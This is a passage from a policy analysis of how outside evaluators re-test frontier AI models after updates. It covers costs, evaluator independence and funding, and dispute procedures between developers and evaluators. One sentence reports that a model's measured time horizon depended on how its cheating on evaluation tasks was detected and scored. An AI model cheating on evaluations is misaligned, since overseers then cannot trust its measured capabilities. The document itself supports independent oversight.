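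The programme's greatest weakness is delay. NIST (2026), in a draft on automating the programme's reviews, acknowledges that the reviews have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and with faster software releases. Lawlor (2025), in conference slides from the security firm Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in the queue in late September 2025 and seven validations issued in August and September. He estimated that about 15 people worked on the programme. His firm works in this market, but public records also show long waits. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs for one Amazon module records 301 days in the "Review Pending" stage.

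According to the 2024 manual, billing added an average of 60 days to the process, and review did not begin until the invoice was paid. The invented developer would finish eight more refreshes in that time. A published price is of little use to that developer unless the evaluator has also reserved staff to do the work, and the need to reserve them is the strongest argument for a retainer.

### What the weekly refreshes would cost

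A full re-evaluation after each of the twelve refreshes in Change C would cost $3.6 million. Screening them all would cost $360,000, plus $120,000 for all three agentic suites each time a screening fails. If *q* is the chance that a screening leads to the agentic suites, the expected cost in dollars is

12 × (30,000 + *q* × 120,000) = 360,000 + 1,440,000*q*

With *q* at 10%, this gives $504,000. If escalations are independent, the probability of at least one in the quarter is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. The developer should therefore budget for an escalation and not treat it as an emergency.

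A single full re-evaluation at the end of the quarter would cost $300,000, but the first eleven refreshes would go into use untested. If a fault were equally likely to appear in any of the twelve, it would remain in the product for five and a half weeks on average before the test. The evaluator would then have to find out which refresh caused it. It could do so in four repeats of the failed suite by testing the middle version of the remaining range each time, which would cost $20,000 for an automated suite or $160,000 for an agentic one. This works only if the fault persisted and the developer kept the old snapshots.

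The value of *q* does not affect the ranking of these three options. Screening every refresh costs more than one full re-evaluation even if no screening fails, and half as much as twelve full re-evaluations even if every screening fails. But *q* does matter when the developer considers a full re-evaluation every month, for $900,000.

| Chance that a screening escalates | Expected cost of screening every refresh | Compared with monthly full re-evaluations |
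|---|---|---|
| 0% | $360,000 | $540,000 cheaper |
| 5% | $432,000 | $468,000 cheaper |
| 10% | $504,000 | $396,000 cheaper |
| 25% | $720,000 | $180,000 cheaper |
| 37.5% | $900,000 | Same price |
| 50% | $1,080,000 | $180,000 more expensive |

The cost of screening also depends on how much further testing each failure triggers. If every failed screening led to all the remaining suites, including expert red-teaming, each escalation would cost $270,000. Screening would then cost $684,000 at a 10% escalation rate and would become more expensive than monthly full re-evaluations at a rate of about 17%.

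The escalation rate could easily exceed 10% even if no refresh were harmful. If each of the six automated suites has a 5% false-alarm rate and any alarm triggers the agentic suites, 26% of screenings will escalate by chance alone. The expected cost for the quarter is then about $741,000, of which $381,000 goes to investigating false alarms. To keep chance escalations down to 10%, each suite needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%. Because the statistical settings affect the price, the parties should negotiate the two together. Better precision requires more test items, but for automated suites these are probably much cheaper than repeated false alarms.

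An expected cost also hides the spread. With *q* at 10%, the possible bills are as follows.

| Escalations in the quarter | Probability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | $360,000 |
| One | 38% | $480,000 |
| Two | 23% | $600,000 |
| Three or more | 11% | $720,000 or more |

An evaluator that agreed to do everything for $504,000 would lose at least $96,000 in about a third of quarters. A large evaluator could average out these losses over many clients, but a small one might not survive a bad year. Escalations may also cluster, because refreshes that share a training method can share its faults. Clustering doesn't change the expected cost, but it makes both inexpensive and very expensive quarters more likely.

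Screening every refresh cannot replace a full re-evaluation at the end, because the screenings never include expert red-teaming. The most complete affordable option is to do both, with the full re-evaluation replacing the twelfth screening, which would cost $762,000. The change plan that screens every fourth refresh and adds one agentic suite each time costs $210,000 before any escalation. If a tenth of refreshes introduced a lasting fault that the next screening caught, and each failed screening led to the two remaining agentic suites, the expected cost would be about $293,000. The plan would then cost about as much as one full re-evaluation and find most such faults sooner, but it would still include no red-teaming.

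For a developer that wants every refresh tested, the easiest price to administer is probably a monthly retainer of $120,000, which covers four screenings and keeps specialists available. Each agentic suite that the escalation rules require would cost another $40,000, and investigations would be billed hourly, up to a cap. The parties could also agree to renegotiate after a third escalation in one quarter. If each screening had a 10% chance of escalating, a quarter's twelve screenings would produce three or more escalations only 11% of the time, so a third would suggest that the model was changing more than the parties had assumed when they set the price.

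### Bundling, splitting and relabelling

If an evaluator charges $42,000 per change, a developer can save $126,000 by releasing four refreshes as one. Bundling gives customers fewer versions and lets the evaluator test each more thoroughly, but it delays repairs until the next bundle and makes a failure harder to trace. Under a retainer that already covers four screenings a month, the developer has no financial reason to bundle.

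When the price of re-evaluation depends on the class of change, suppliers have a reason to split a large change into smaller ones. NIST compares a modified module with its previously validated version. To qualify as an update, the module must change by less than 30% in each of five kinds of security-relevant item, including algorithms, services and self-tests. Changing two of ten services counts as 20%. A manufacturer that wants to change four of ten could apparently submit two updates of two services each and pay NIST $11,000, rather than at least $16,000 for a full submission, although the laboratory's fees and a second wait in the queue may cancel the saving. An AI developer that releases weekly doesn't face these obstacles, so an AI contract should calculate the class from the total difference since the baseline, much as a cumulative trigger does.

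NIST also stops manufacturers from adding unrelated changes to a cheap submission. A vulnerability fix may include other changes only if the fix directly affects them. An update for a new platform may not include ordinary bug fixes. Likewise, an AI developer that gets a discount for repairing its filter should not be able to include a new fine-tune in the same release at the discounted price.

Relabelling is the hardest to detect. The developer in the example could describe Change A as a prompt edit and not mention the looser filter. Under the encryption programme, the laboratory has to check that the manufacturer made no other modifications, even by accident, and NIST can decide that a supposed update needs a full submission. The laboratory receives two or three penalty points for significant errors, such as failing to identify changes, and five for deliberately misrepresenting a module.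 If it accumulates 12 points in two years, NIST recommends suspending its accreditation. These penalties give the laboratory a reason to reject a misleading description of a change, even though the manufacturer is its customer.

A private AI agreement has no accreditation to take away, and a financial penalty would have to be very large. Suppose that hiding the looser filter saves the developer $150,000 of expert red-teaming, and the evaluator discovers one such case in four. A developer that is caught has to pay for the red-teaming after all, plus the penalty. On average, hiding the filter stops being profitable only if the penalty is at least

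$150,000 × 0.75 / 0.25 = $450,000

Few developers would sign a contract with a penalty larger than the price of the baseline. Better detection reduces the penalty needed. If the evaluator caught three cases in four, $50,000 would be enough. Paying to check the change log is therefore likely to do more good than setting a severe penalty that neither side expects to enforce.

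## Who pays, and what payment does to independence

A developer that signs the $120,000 monthly retainer in the invented example will pay an evaluator $1.44 million a year for work that includes telling it when its updates are unsafe. Both sides have an interest in showing that the money doesn't affect the findings. Evaluators have published rules meant to protect their independence, but they disagree about whether to take the developer's money at all.

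### What evaluators accept today

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors by paying for their work, covering the cost of using its models, or both, though some decline. The company says that no payment depends on the results.

METR is one of the evaluators that accept no compensation for their risk assessments. Its assessments include capability tests of new models and reviews of developers' own risk reports. Most of its income comes from donations, including some from Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but in an earlier fundraising post its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and METR got less than half its funding this way.

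METR uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it evaluates. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that this access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations "cordial". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. So an evaluator that accepts no fees can still have something to lose by offending a developer.

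Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite position on fees. Apollo generally asks for a fair market price because it believes evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, though it is open to other mechanisms once the field matures. It rejects payment that depends on the outcome, and it won't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

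SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, asks companies to cover its costs in some engagements and takes no payment in others. It discloses which in every public report. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for how evaluators work. To follow the standard on conflicts of interest, SecureBio discloses its funding and other possible conflicts, refuses payment that depends on results, and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work. The standard evidently allows fees, since SecureBio charges some developers while following it.

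AEF-1 also covers working conditions. According to NPR, the standard advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four.

Government institutes are publicly funded. Brundage and colleagues put the British institute's budget at £66 million a year, with more than 100 technical staff, and note that its American counterpart has far less. AISI argues that outside evaluations are often seen as legitimate because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test. Public funding helps avoid such conflicts, but an institute still needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

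These rules would matter little if the evaluator earned most of its money from the developer through other business. Accenture owns the firm that will evaluate Anthropic's models, and also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in either company's press release. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A re-evaluation agreement should therefore require the evaluator to disclose all its business with the developer, as well as its testing fees.

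### Why re-testing sharpens the conflict

Banning payment that depends on results works reasonably well for a single evaluation. But in a series of re-evaluations, the result of one test helps determine whether the evaluator gets paid for another, even if the contract fixes the price of each test.

Suppose a screening of the sixth refresh ends close to the agreed margin, and the verdict depends on whether the evaluator throws out a few ambiguous answers. If it reports a failure, it earns another $120,000 for three agentic suites. If it reports a pass, it earns nothing extra but keeps a contented client. Assume that both kinds of work are equally profitable and that the evaluator is thinking only about money. Reporting a failure then pays only if it raises the chance of losing next year's retainer by less than

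$120,000 / $1,440,000 ≈ 8.3 percentage points

An evaluator hoping for renewal has a reason to be lenient, because one awkward finding could easily hurt its chances. Once it knows the contract will end, it has a reason to be strict, since it can bill for extra tests and has no renewal to protect. The bias can therefore change direction during a single contract, which makes it hard to correct for afterwards.

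*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares direct payment with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on the rating. An AI developer may have even more leverage, because outside evaluation is mostly voluntary and the developer can often go without it. But a developer with a re-evaluation contract can't change evaluators as easily as a bank could change agencies, because a new evaluator would have to rebuild the tests and establish its own baseline.

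Fixed margins and escalation rules remove most of the evaluator's discretion, but someone still has to read transcripts and decide which tasks were broken. The parties could hire a second evaluator for the follow-up tests, so that the first gains nothing by reporting a failure. In the invented example, each agentic suite would then cost about $13,000 more than a repeat by the first evaluator, mainly because the second has to set up the harness and work out how to elicit the model's abilities. A cheaper safeguard is for the second evaluator to repeat a random tenth of the screenings, whether the model passed or failed. With twelve screenings a quarter, that would cost about $36,000 on average and could expose both mistaken passes and mistaken failures.

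Rotation and disclosure deal with other problems. GovAI says that rotation reduces the familiarity that builds up over repeated engagements, while disclosure makes other sources of bias visible. Koivula and Tlaie also favour replacing an assessor after a set period, and cite Britain's rules for listed companies. In re-evaluation, however, rotation interrupts the series of comparable results. The best time to rotate is at a full re-evaluation, when the outgoing and incoming evaluators can both test the same snapshot once and any difference between their methods can be seen before the handover.

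### Alternatives to payment by the developer

Brundage and colleagues list other sources of money, including insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and companies that use the models in high-stakes work. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they don't recommend any funding arrangement because there is little evidence on how well each one works.

| Source of money | Who would choose the evaluator | Main difficulty for re-evaluation |
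|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer | The evaluator wants the contract renewed |
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund | Companies can stop contributing |
| Compulsory levy | An independent administrator | It needs a law, and assignment may be slow |
| Public budget | The government | Limited staff, and taxpayers carry the cost |
| Insurance | The insurer | Insurers care only about losses they cover |

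Direct payment is fast because the parties can start a test without anyone else's approval. Apollo's argument for it is also limited but sound, since an evaluator with no income can't keep specialists free for a weekly product. The most practical improvement is to make the money hard to withdraw. The developer could pay a year's fees in advance to a neutral account-holder, which would release them as the evaluator delivers each agreed stage of the work. If the contract also kept the fees payable after an early cancellation, the developer could not punish a bad result until the end of the year, when it could still refuse to renew.

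An industry fund would choose the evaluators itself, so developers would not decide whether to renew their contracts. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated in July 2025 at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. In the invented example, the most complete package, which screens every refresh and fully re-evaluates the model each quarter, costs about $3 million a year per model, so even the smallest contribution would cover three models.

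Rivals that pool money to buy a service raise competition law concerns. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent non-profit run the fund, as one did at first for the AI Safety Fund, an existing industry scheme. That seems reasonable, but their answer to companies that stop paying is weaker, because the fund would depend on voluntary contributions. Even a legally separate body can remain dependent on its funder. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the first six years of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

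A compulsory levy would remove that dependence. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay in advance into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. A company could challenge an assignment by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

They cite two American precedents, but neither quite fits. Public companies pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews of trial results since 1992. Neither fee funds the audits or trials themselves, which are the counterpart of the testing here. A closer precedent is Britain's financial regulator, which can order an independent "skilled person" review of a firm. The firm pays, and the regulator may appoint the reviewer. This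 arrangement could work well after a serious incident, when a developer has the strongest reason to want a friendly evaluator.

The main practical objection to a levy is delay. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting detailed plans, and a committee would award it, which could take longer than the week between two refreshes. The administrator could avoid this by assigning one evaluator to a model for a year, including all the re-tests that the agreed triggers require. Kalkar and colleagues also propose a protected reserve for retesting, replication and incidents. Documented triggers would release the money, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the work. Two parties with a private contract could copy this by putting a small reserve under a neutral third party's control.

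A levy also has to account for how often each developer changes its model. If the fee depends only on capital spending, a company that updates twice a year subsidises one that updates every week. Kalkar and colleagues would instead set fees in bands according to the expected workload, including material changes. That is fairer, but it again gives developers an incentive to forecast few changes and call the rest immaterial. Adjusting the fee at the end of the year to match the change log would help, provided that someone checks the log.

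Public funding would avoid commercial pressure on the evaluator, but taxpayers would pay for a risk that profitable companies create. Kalkar and colleagues also argue for charging the companies on economic grounds, because those who carry out a risky activity know most about its dangers and may spend too little on understanding them. A partial subsidy is easier to defend. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and keeps its reviewers separate from both funders. Public money would be most useful for work that no single client wants to buy, such as shared test suites and random checks on other evaluators.

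Insurers have perhaps the best incentives in theory. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk and gains nothing from needless tests, so it has a reason to ask for a re-evaluation only when a modification makes claims more likely. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, unlike car accidents, and that insurance will need clear liability laws before it can work this way. Even with such laws, insurance would miss harm that never leads to a claim. For example, a sycophantic update that gives millions of people slightly worse advice might not cost an insurer anything.

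All these schemes would change several things at once, including who selects the evaluator, who pays, how the fee is set and who checks the work. If a trial of a complete scheme produced tougher reports, nobody could tell which change was responsible. This matters because some changes are much easier to adopt than others. Two companies could agree to draw an evaluator by lot from a list of qualified ones, while a levy needs legislation. A more informative first trial would keep developers paying directly, assign evaluators at random for some re-tests, and compare their findings with those of evaluators the developers chose. But with only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, such a trial would probably detect only large effects.

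Changing who pays also doesn't guarantee access. A fund could have paid SecureBio generously and SecureBio might still not have had a fifth day with Astra. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that might lose them access to future models, and METR's disclosure suggests that this pressure exists even where no fee is paid. Whichever payment scheme the parties choose, the agreement should guarantee access for the whole term, including access to the old snapshots.

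### When a customer fine-tunes the model

Now suppose a downstream modifier, a company that sells customer-service software, makes Change B by fine-tuning the model through the developer's own service. The targeted re-evaluation costs $70,000. The fine-tune is far below the EU's one-third guideline, so the company doesn't take on a provider's legal duties, but that doesn't settle who should pay for the re-evaluation.

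The modifier creates the cost of re-evaluation by deciding to fine-tune and choosing the data, but the developer controls most of what the evaluator needs. On a hosted service, the modifier doesn't hold the weights and may be unable to switch off the filter or obtain the baseline results. Kalkar and colleagues observe that companies using other companies' models rarely have the information they need from developers to evaluate those models in context. The evaluator therefore has to get access from the developer, and the training data and intended use from the modifier.

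Both companies benefit from the result. The modifier can show its customers that the product is safe, and the developer learns how fine-tuning affects its safeguards. The people who use the product benefit too, although they have no say in the contract.

Charging the modifier gives it a reason to check its data and to fine-tune only when the improvement is worth the cost. But $70,000 could be more than a small company earns from the fine-tune, in which case it will probably skip the test. This is partly solved by the fact that many products don't need a full outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues describe a model that screens job applicants in one product and drafts emails in another, where only the first may need independent testing. For a chatbot that explains refunds, it might be enough for the developer to run the six automated suites as part of its fine-tuning service, for much less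 than an evaluator charges for a separate engagement.

If the developer withdraws the original model, the modifier has to fine-tune a newer one and test the product again, even if the modifier was satisfied with the old version. It seems fair for the developer to pay for at least part of that test if it withdraws the model earlier than it promised.

The developer could instead pay for all testing of its customers' fine-tunes and recover the money through its prices. It already has the necessary access and probably the test software. Kalkar and colleagues would charge frontier companies because they create the risk and profit from it, but so does a customer who weakens a model's refusals and sells the result.

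If 40 customers each fine-tuned a model once a quarter, re-evaluation would cost $2.8 million a quarter. If the developer split that evenly, careful customers would pay for careless ones, since a company that checked every dialogue would be charged as much as one that uploaded its archive unread. The developer could reduce this problem by charging customers for the extra tests after a failed screening. Because the developer earns money from fine-tuning, an outside evaluator should set the pass marks.

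A shared baseline fund would separate the common costs from the individual ones. Without access to an existing baseline, each modifier would have to commission its own for $300,000 and then pay $70,000 to test its fine-tune. For 40 modifiers of the same model, the two approaches cost

separate baselines: 40 × ($300,000 + $70,000) = $14.8 million

shared baseline: $300,000 + 40 × $70,000 = $3.1 million

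The shared baseline cuts the cost from $370,000 to $77,500 each. Companies might wait for others to pay and then use the results, but the developer could prevent this by adding a small surcharge to every fine-tuning job and passing the money to the fund. Kalkar and colleagues want companies that use others' models to contribute to their proposed pool as the market grows. They would spend part of the pool on reusable test methods and make the results available to everyone on equal terms.

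Nearly all of this saving depends on the developer's cooperation. If the developer shares its baseline results with modifiers and keeps the tested snapshot available, modifiers don't need to buy another baseline. The fund could then subsidise tests for small companies whose products carry serious risks.

The fairest division is probably for each company to pay for the tests its own decisions make necessary. The developer would pay for the baseline and for re-tests after it changes or withdraws the underlying model. The modifier would pay $70,000 for a fine-tune that needs outside testing, or the lower price of the developer's automated suites if the product is low-risk. The surcharge could also pay for random checks on modifiers that classify their products as low-risk, since that classification saves them money.

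## Settling disputes between developer and evaluator

Even when the developer and evaluator have agreed who pays for each kind of re-test, they can still disagree about whether a particular test was necessary, or about access, results, publication and extra fees. One procedure won't suit all of these disputes, because a disagreement that affects a release due that week needs a much faster decision than one about an invoice, which can wait a month.

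### Five disputes

| Dispute | Evidence that settles it | Suitable decider | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the change need re-testing? | The change plan and the developer's log | A technical expert on call | Before release |
| Were access and time sufficient? | The agreed access terms and a list of what the evaluator couldn't do | The evaluator for its own conclusions; the expert for a breach of the terms | During testing |
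| Is the result valid? | Transcripts, scoring rules and a repeat run | A technical expert | Within days |
| What may the evaluator publish? | The contract's definition of confidential information | A neutral lawyer who can read the full report | Before the planned publication date |
| Is extra work payable? | The price list and time records | An adjudicator or arbitrator | Within weeks |

A dispute about whether to re-test usually depends on facts that only the developer has. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on an earlier finding that incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create two particular dangers. It considered the new model a low-risk improvement because there were no critical changes to its affordances, architecture or training incentives, though it still measured the model's time horizon. An outsider can learn about architecture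 and training incentives only if the developer shares the information.

Disputes about access are common, and a decision made after the release can't restore the time an evaluator lost. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. For OpenAI's later pilot of embedded evaluation, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment. Mowshowitz quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, who saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there.

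Standard terms are sometimes an obstacle to evaluation. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. The supplier dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations.

The evaluator should decide for itself what its access allows it to conclude. SecureBio states in its public reports when it considers its access insufficient. The contract can also extend the evaluator's deadline by one day for each day of promised access that the developer fails to provide, which would have given SecureBio its fifth day with Astra.

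Disputes about validity often concern scoring. METR (2026) began to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol but found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model. If the parties agreed on a rule for such cases beforehand, an expert can check whether the evaluator followed it. Without such a rule, the most honest solution is probably to report the result under both treatments.

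### Approval, redaction and factual review

OpenAI's contract excerpts require written approval even for non-commercial research and publications. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit its review to those grounds or set a deadline for its answer. Whether an unreleased model remains confidential depends on whether OpenAI has released it to the general public by the proposed publication date. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts the results of non-commercial research on generally available versions. The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they may come from different contracts.

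The rule about publication dates could make a series of re-tests misleading. If a refresh fails its screening and the developer never releases it, the failure stays confidential. Readers who see only the results for released versions might conclude that every update passed. The parties could avoid this by agreeing that the evaluator may always publish how many versions it tested and how many failed.

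SecureBio shows developers its public reports in advance so they can identify confidential business information for redaction. It doesn't let them redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and it discloses whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

These terms could conflict when SecureBio finds something bad in an unreleased model. Its policy protects unfavourable findings, but a clause like OpenAI's would let the developer withhold approval because the model isn't public. A signed contract would normally override an evaluator's published policy. SecureBio has published its own reports after testing OpenAI models before release, including GPT-5.5, so OpenAI has presumably accepted different terms or approved publication.

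The same tension exists at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that the company is developing:

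- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
- Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

METR is in the highest tier and SecureBio in the lowest. SecureBio's policy forbids developers to hide unfavourable findings, yet Anthropic can apparently refuse to approve SecureBio's review. SecureBio may not be breaking its own rules, because the policy is written for model assessments and SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more rights after this review.

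Disclosing redactions is a safeguard that takes little effort. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, begins with a statement that METR redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. After METR published its report on GPT-5, METR employee Lucas Sato listed what was missing, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the redactions had not affected the report's conclusions or tone.

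Such statements don't remove all pressure. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a communications team is likely to care about more than trade secrets. METR and Redwood changed the emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, though they said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

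At UMass Chan Medical School's AI Assurance Lab, an applicant may use the factual review to correct errors about the system, its version, configuration and workflow, and the test conditions. The applicant can't change the ratings, the conclusions or the criteria the lab set beforehand.

This is a good model for an AI agreement, but a corrected fact can overturn a conclusion. If the developer proves that the evaluator tested the old refusal filter, the finding about the new one has no support, and the evaluator should repeat the test instead of just rewording the report. The developer should have a short deadline for raising such errors, perhaps three working days. Otherwise, it could use factual review to delay bad news.

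### Experts, arbitrators and standing boards

In expert determination, the parties let a neutral specialist decide a technical question. The decision is binding unless the parties have agreed otherwise, according to *What is Expert Determination?* by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Financier Worldwide's *Expert determination for technical disputes* says the process usually involves one expert, brief written submissions, no formal hearing and a decision within a fixed number of days.

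Arbitration works more like a private court. WIPO describes it as a more structured legal process that often covers a broader dispute and ends in a final, enforceable award. An arbitrator would be better suited to deciding what "confidential information" means in a contract, and an expert to deciding whether a grader had marked answers correctly.

The parties can combine expert determination with arbitration. Under the model clause in WIPO's *Future Disputes*, the expert's decision is binding unless one party requests arbitration within a set period (WIPO suggests 30 days).

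The UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) has drafted a similar procedure, called adjudication, for long projects that can't stop for every disagreement. Under the model clauses in UNCITRAL (2024), the adjudicator has 30 days to decide, or up to 60 in exceptional cases. The parties must comply at once, even if one of them takes the same dispute to arbitration, where the arbitrators consider it afresh. UNCITRAL reports that most parties accept the adjudicator's decision. UNCITRAL's fastest full arbitration takes 45 days from the arbitrators' appointment, or up to 90 if they extend it.

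Finding a suitable adjudicator takes time, so UNCITRAL suggests keeping one on call or setting up a standing dispute board at the start of the project. That costs more but may prevent some disputes. Someone chosen years earlier may have developed a conflict of interest or lack the right expertise, so the contract should also name an organisation that can appoint a replacement.

The contract must also state whether the board's decisions are binding. CMS's *NEC4* discusses a standard construction contract in which a dispute board makes recommendations. A party that wants to go to court or arbitration must object within four weeks, but CMS finds it unclear whether a recommendation becomes binding if nobody objects.

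### How a construction contract handles changes

The same standard contract, NEC4, has a detailed procedure for pricing unexpected changes. NEC's *Compensation events* explains how a contractor can claim extra time or money when, for example, the client's project manager changes the scope of the work or the contractor meets unexpected ground conditions.

1. **Notice.** The contractor normally has eight weeks to notify the project manager. If it misses the deadline, it loses the claim, however strong its case.
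2. **Reply.** The project manager has a week to decide whether the claim is valid. If there is no reply, the contract treats the claim as valid, even if it wouldn't otherwise qualify.
3. **Quotation.** The contractor has three weeks to submit a price, and Designing Buildings' *Compensation event* gives the project manager two weeks to respond. If the quotation is late, the project manager must set the price, as NEC explains in its guidance on assessments.
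4. **Interim decision.** A party that still disagrees can go to an adjudicator. In the timetable described by CICES, a professional body for civil engineering surveyors, it has seven days after giving notice to refer the dispute, and the adjudicator then has 28 days to decide.
5. **Later challenge.** The decision becomes final unless a party gives notice within four weeks that it is dissatisfied.

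The last step can itself cause a dispute. NEC's *The importance of a valid notice of dissatisfaction after adjudication* describes a case about a bus interchange in Bolton, where the client lost an adjudication over delays. The client's lawyer wrote to the contractor's lawyer within the four weeks, but the contractor argued that the notice was too vague and had gone to the wrong address. The judge accepted the notice because it made clear that the client disputed the decision and wanted it reversed. A later email to the contractor's commercial team did not count as valid notice. An AI contract should therefore name one address for formal notices, especially if engineers from the two companies talk every day in a shared chat.

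### When the release is days away

Much of this procedure would work well for disputes about money. For instance, if the developer doesn't answer a re-test request within two working days, the contract could treat the request as accepted and the work as payable. The evaluator would also have to claim for extra work promptly, rather than in one large bill at the end of the year.

The timetable is too slow for disputes over re-evaluating AI models. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the adjudicator's decision arrives 11 weeks after the first notice, and by then the hypothetical developer has released 11 more refreshes. UNCITRAL's 30 days would also be too long.

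A decision within two days is realistic only if the parties have already chosen the expert, checked for conflicts of interest and signed the confidentiality agreements. They also have to ask a narrow question. An expert can quickly decide whether the change plan covers a particular fine-tune, but not whether the model is safe.

A neutral expert may be hard to find, because many of the few people with the right skills already work for a developer or an evaluator. Reuters reports that companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If such rules also covered neutral experts, even fewer would be available, so the contract should name two or three people in order of preference.

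The expert may need to see secrets from both sides. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both evaluators and model owners need protection. A developer that saw the evaluator's private questions during a dispute could train its next model on them. SecureBio keeps some test tasks entirely private and gives developers only summary statistics for others, so that they can't train towards particular tasks.

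UNCITRAL's notes allow arbitrators to restrict sensitive evidence to experts. Under a similar clause in an AI contract, an expert could examine the developer's logs and the evaluator's questions separately, then give each side a short explanation. But neither party can correct a mistake about evidence it hasn't seen, which is a good reason to allow a fuller review later.

That review can't reverse some decisions. UNCITRAL warns that a dispute may be unsuitable for adjudication if the remedy is irreversible and money can't make up for it. This applies to publishing a trade secret or releasing a model's weights. If a dispute over publication is urgent, the lawyer could order the evaluator to withhold only the disputed detail and let it disclose immediately that something has been withheld.

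### What happens while a dispute is open

The contract also needs a default rule for the product, because even a two-day decision may come after the planned release.

| Default rule | Who gains from delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the release | The evaluator gains bargaining power, and rivals gain time | Useful improvements wait too |
| Keep the earlier version in service | The evaluator, and customers who prefer the old version | The old version may have the fault that the change was meant to repair |
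| Release with the disagreement disclosed | The developer | Customers bear the risk |
| Treat the change as the higher class | The evaluator, if it is paid for the extra tests | Some of the tests may prove unnecessary |

For an ordinary update, a rule that holds the release has the same effect as a rule that keeps the earlier version in service. The two rules differ when the new version is already live, because the developer then has to restore the old one, which took OpenAI about 24 hours with GPT-4o. The contract should therefore require the developer to keep the previous snapshot ready to run.

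Disclosure protects customers only if they see the notice and can choose to stay on the old version. The parties should agree on the notice's wording in advance, or they will have a second dispute about what it may reveal.

Treating the change as the higher class lets the evaluator start the larger tests immediately, but it doesn't settle whether the developer may release the new version before those tests finish. It also gives the evaluator a financial reason to object every time. To reduce that incentive, the developer could pay the disputed fee into a neutral account, and if the expert later decides the tests weren't due, the evaluator would recover its costs but make no profit.

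The most sensible default depends on what could go wrong. If the dispute is about weapons instructions or computer intrusion, the earlier version should stay in service. If it is about the tone of a customer-service bot, releasing the new version with a notice is probably enough. Urgent safety fixes should be released in either case. To discourage stalling, the restriction on release could end if the evaluator misses a deadline.

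### Change B, from objection to decision

In this invented example, the developer says Change B, the customer-service fine-tune, is minor and accepts the $30,000 screening, which finds no problem. The evaluator also asks for all three agentic suites, a targeted test that would add $120,000. Under the contract, the earlier version stays in service during the dispute.

| Working day | Step | What happens |
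|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice | The developer logs the change, describes the data and plans to release on day 6 |
| 3 | Objection | The evaluator reports the screening results, requests the three suites and names the claim that each would test |
| 4 | Evidence | The developer sends the expert its log and puts $120,000 in a neutral account; the evaluator sends its baseline transcripts |
| 6 | Decision | The expert orders two of the three suites |
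| 10 | Testing | Both suites finish without finding a decline |
| 11 | Release | The new version goes live a week late |

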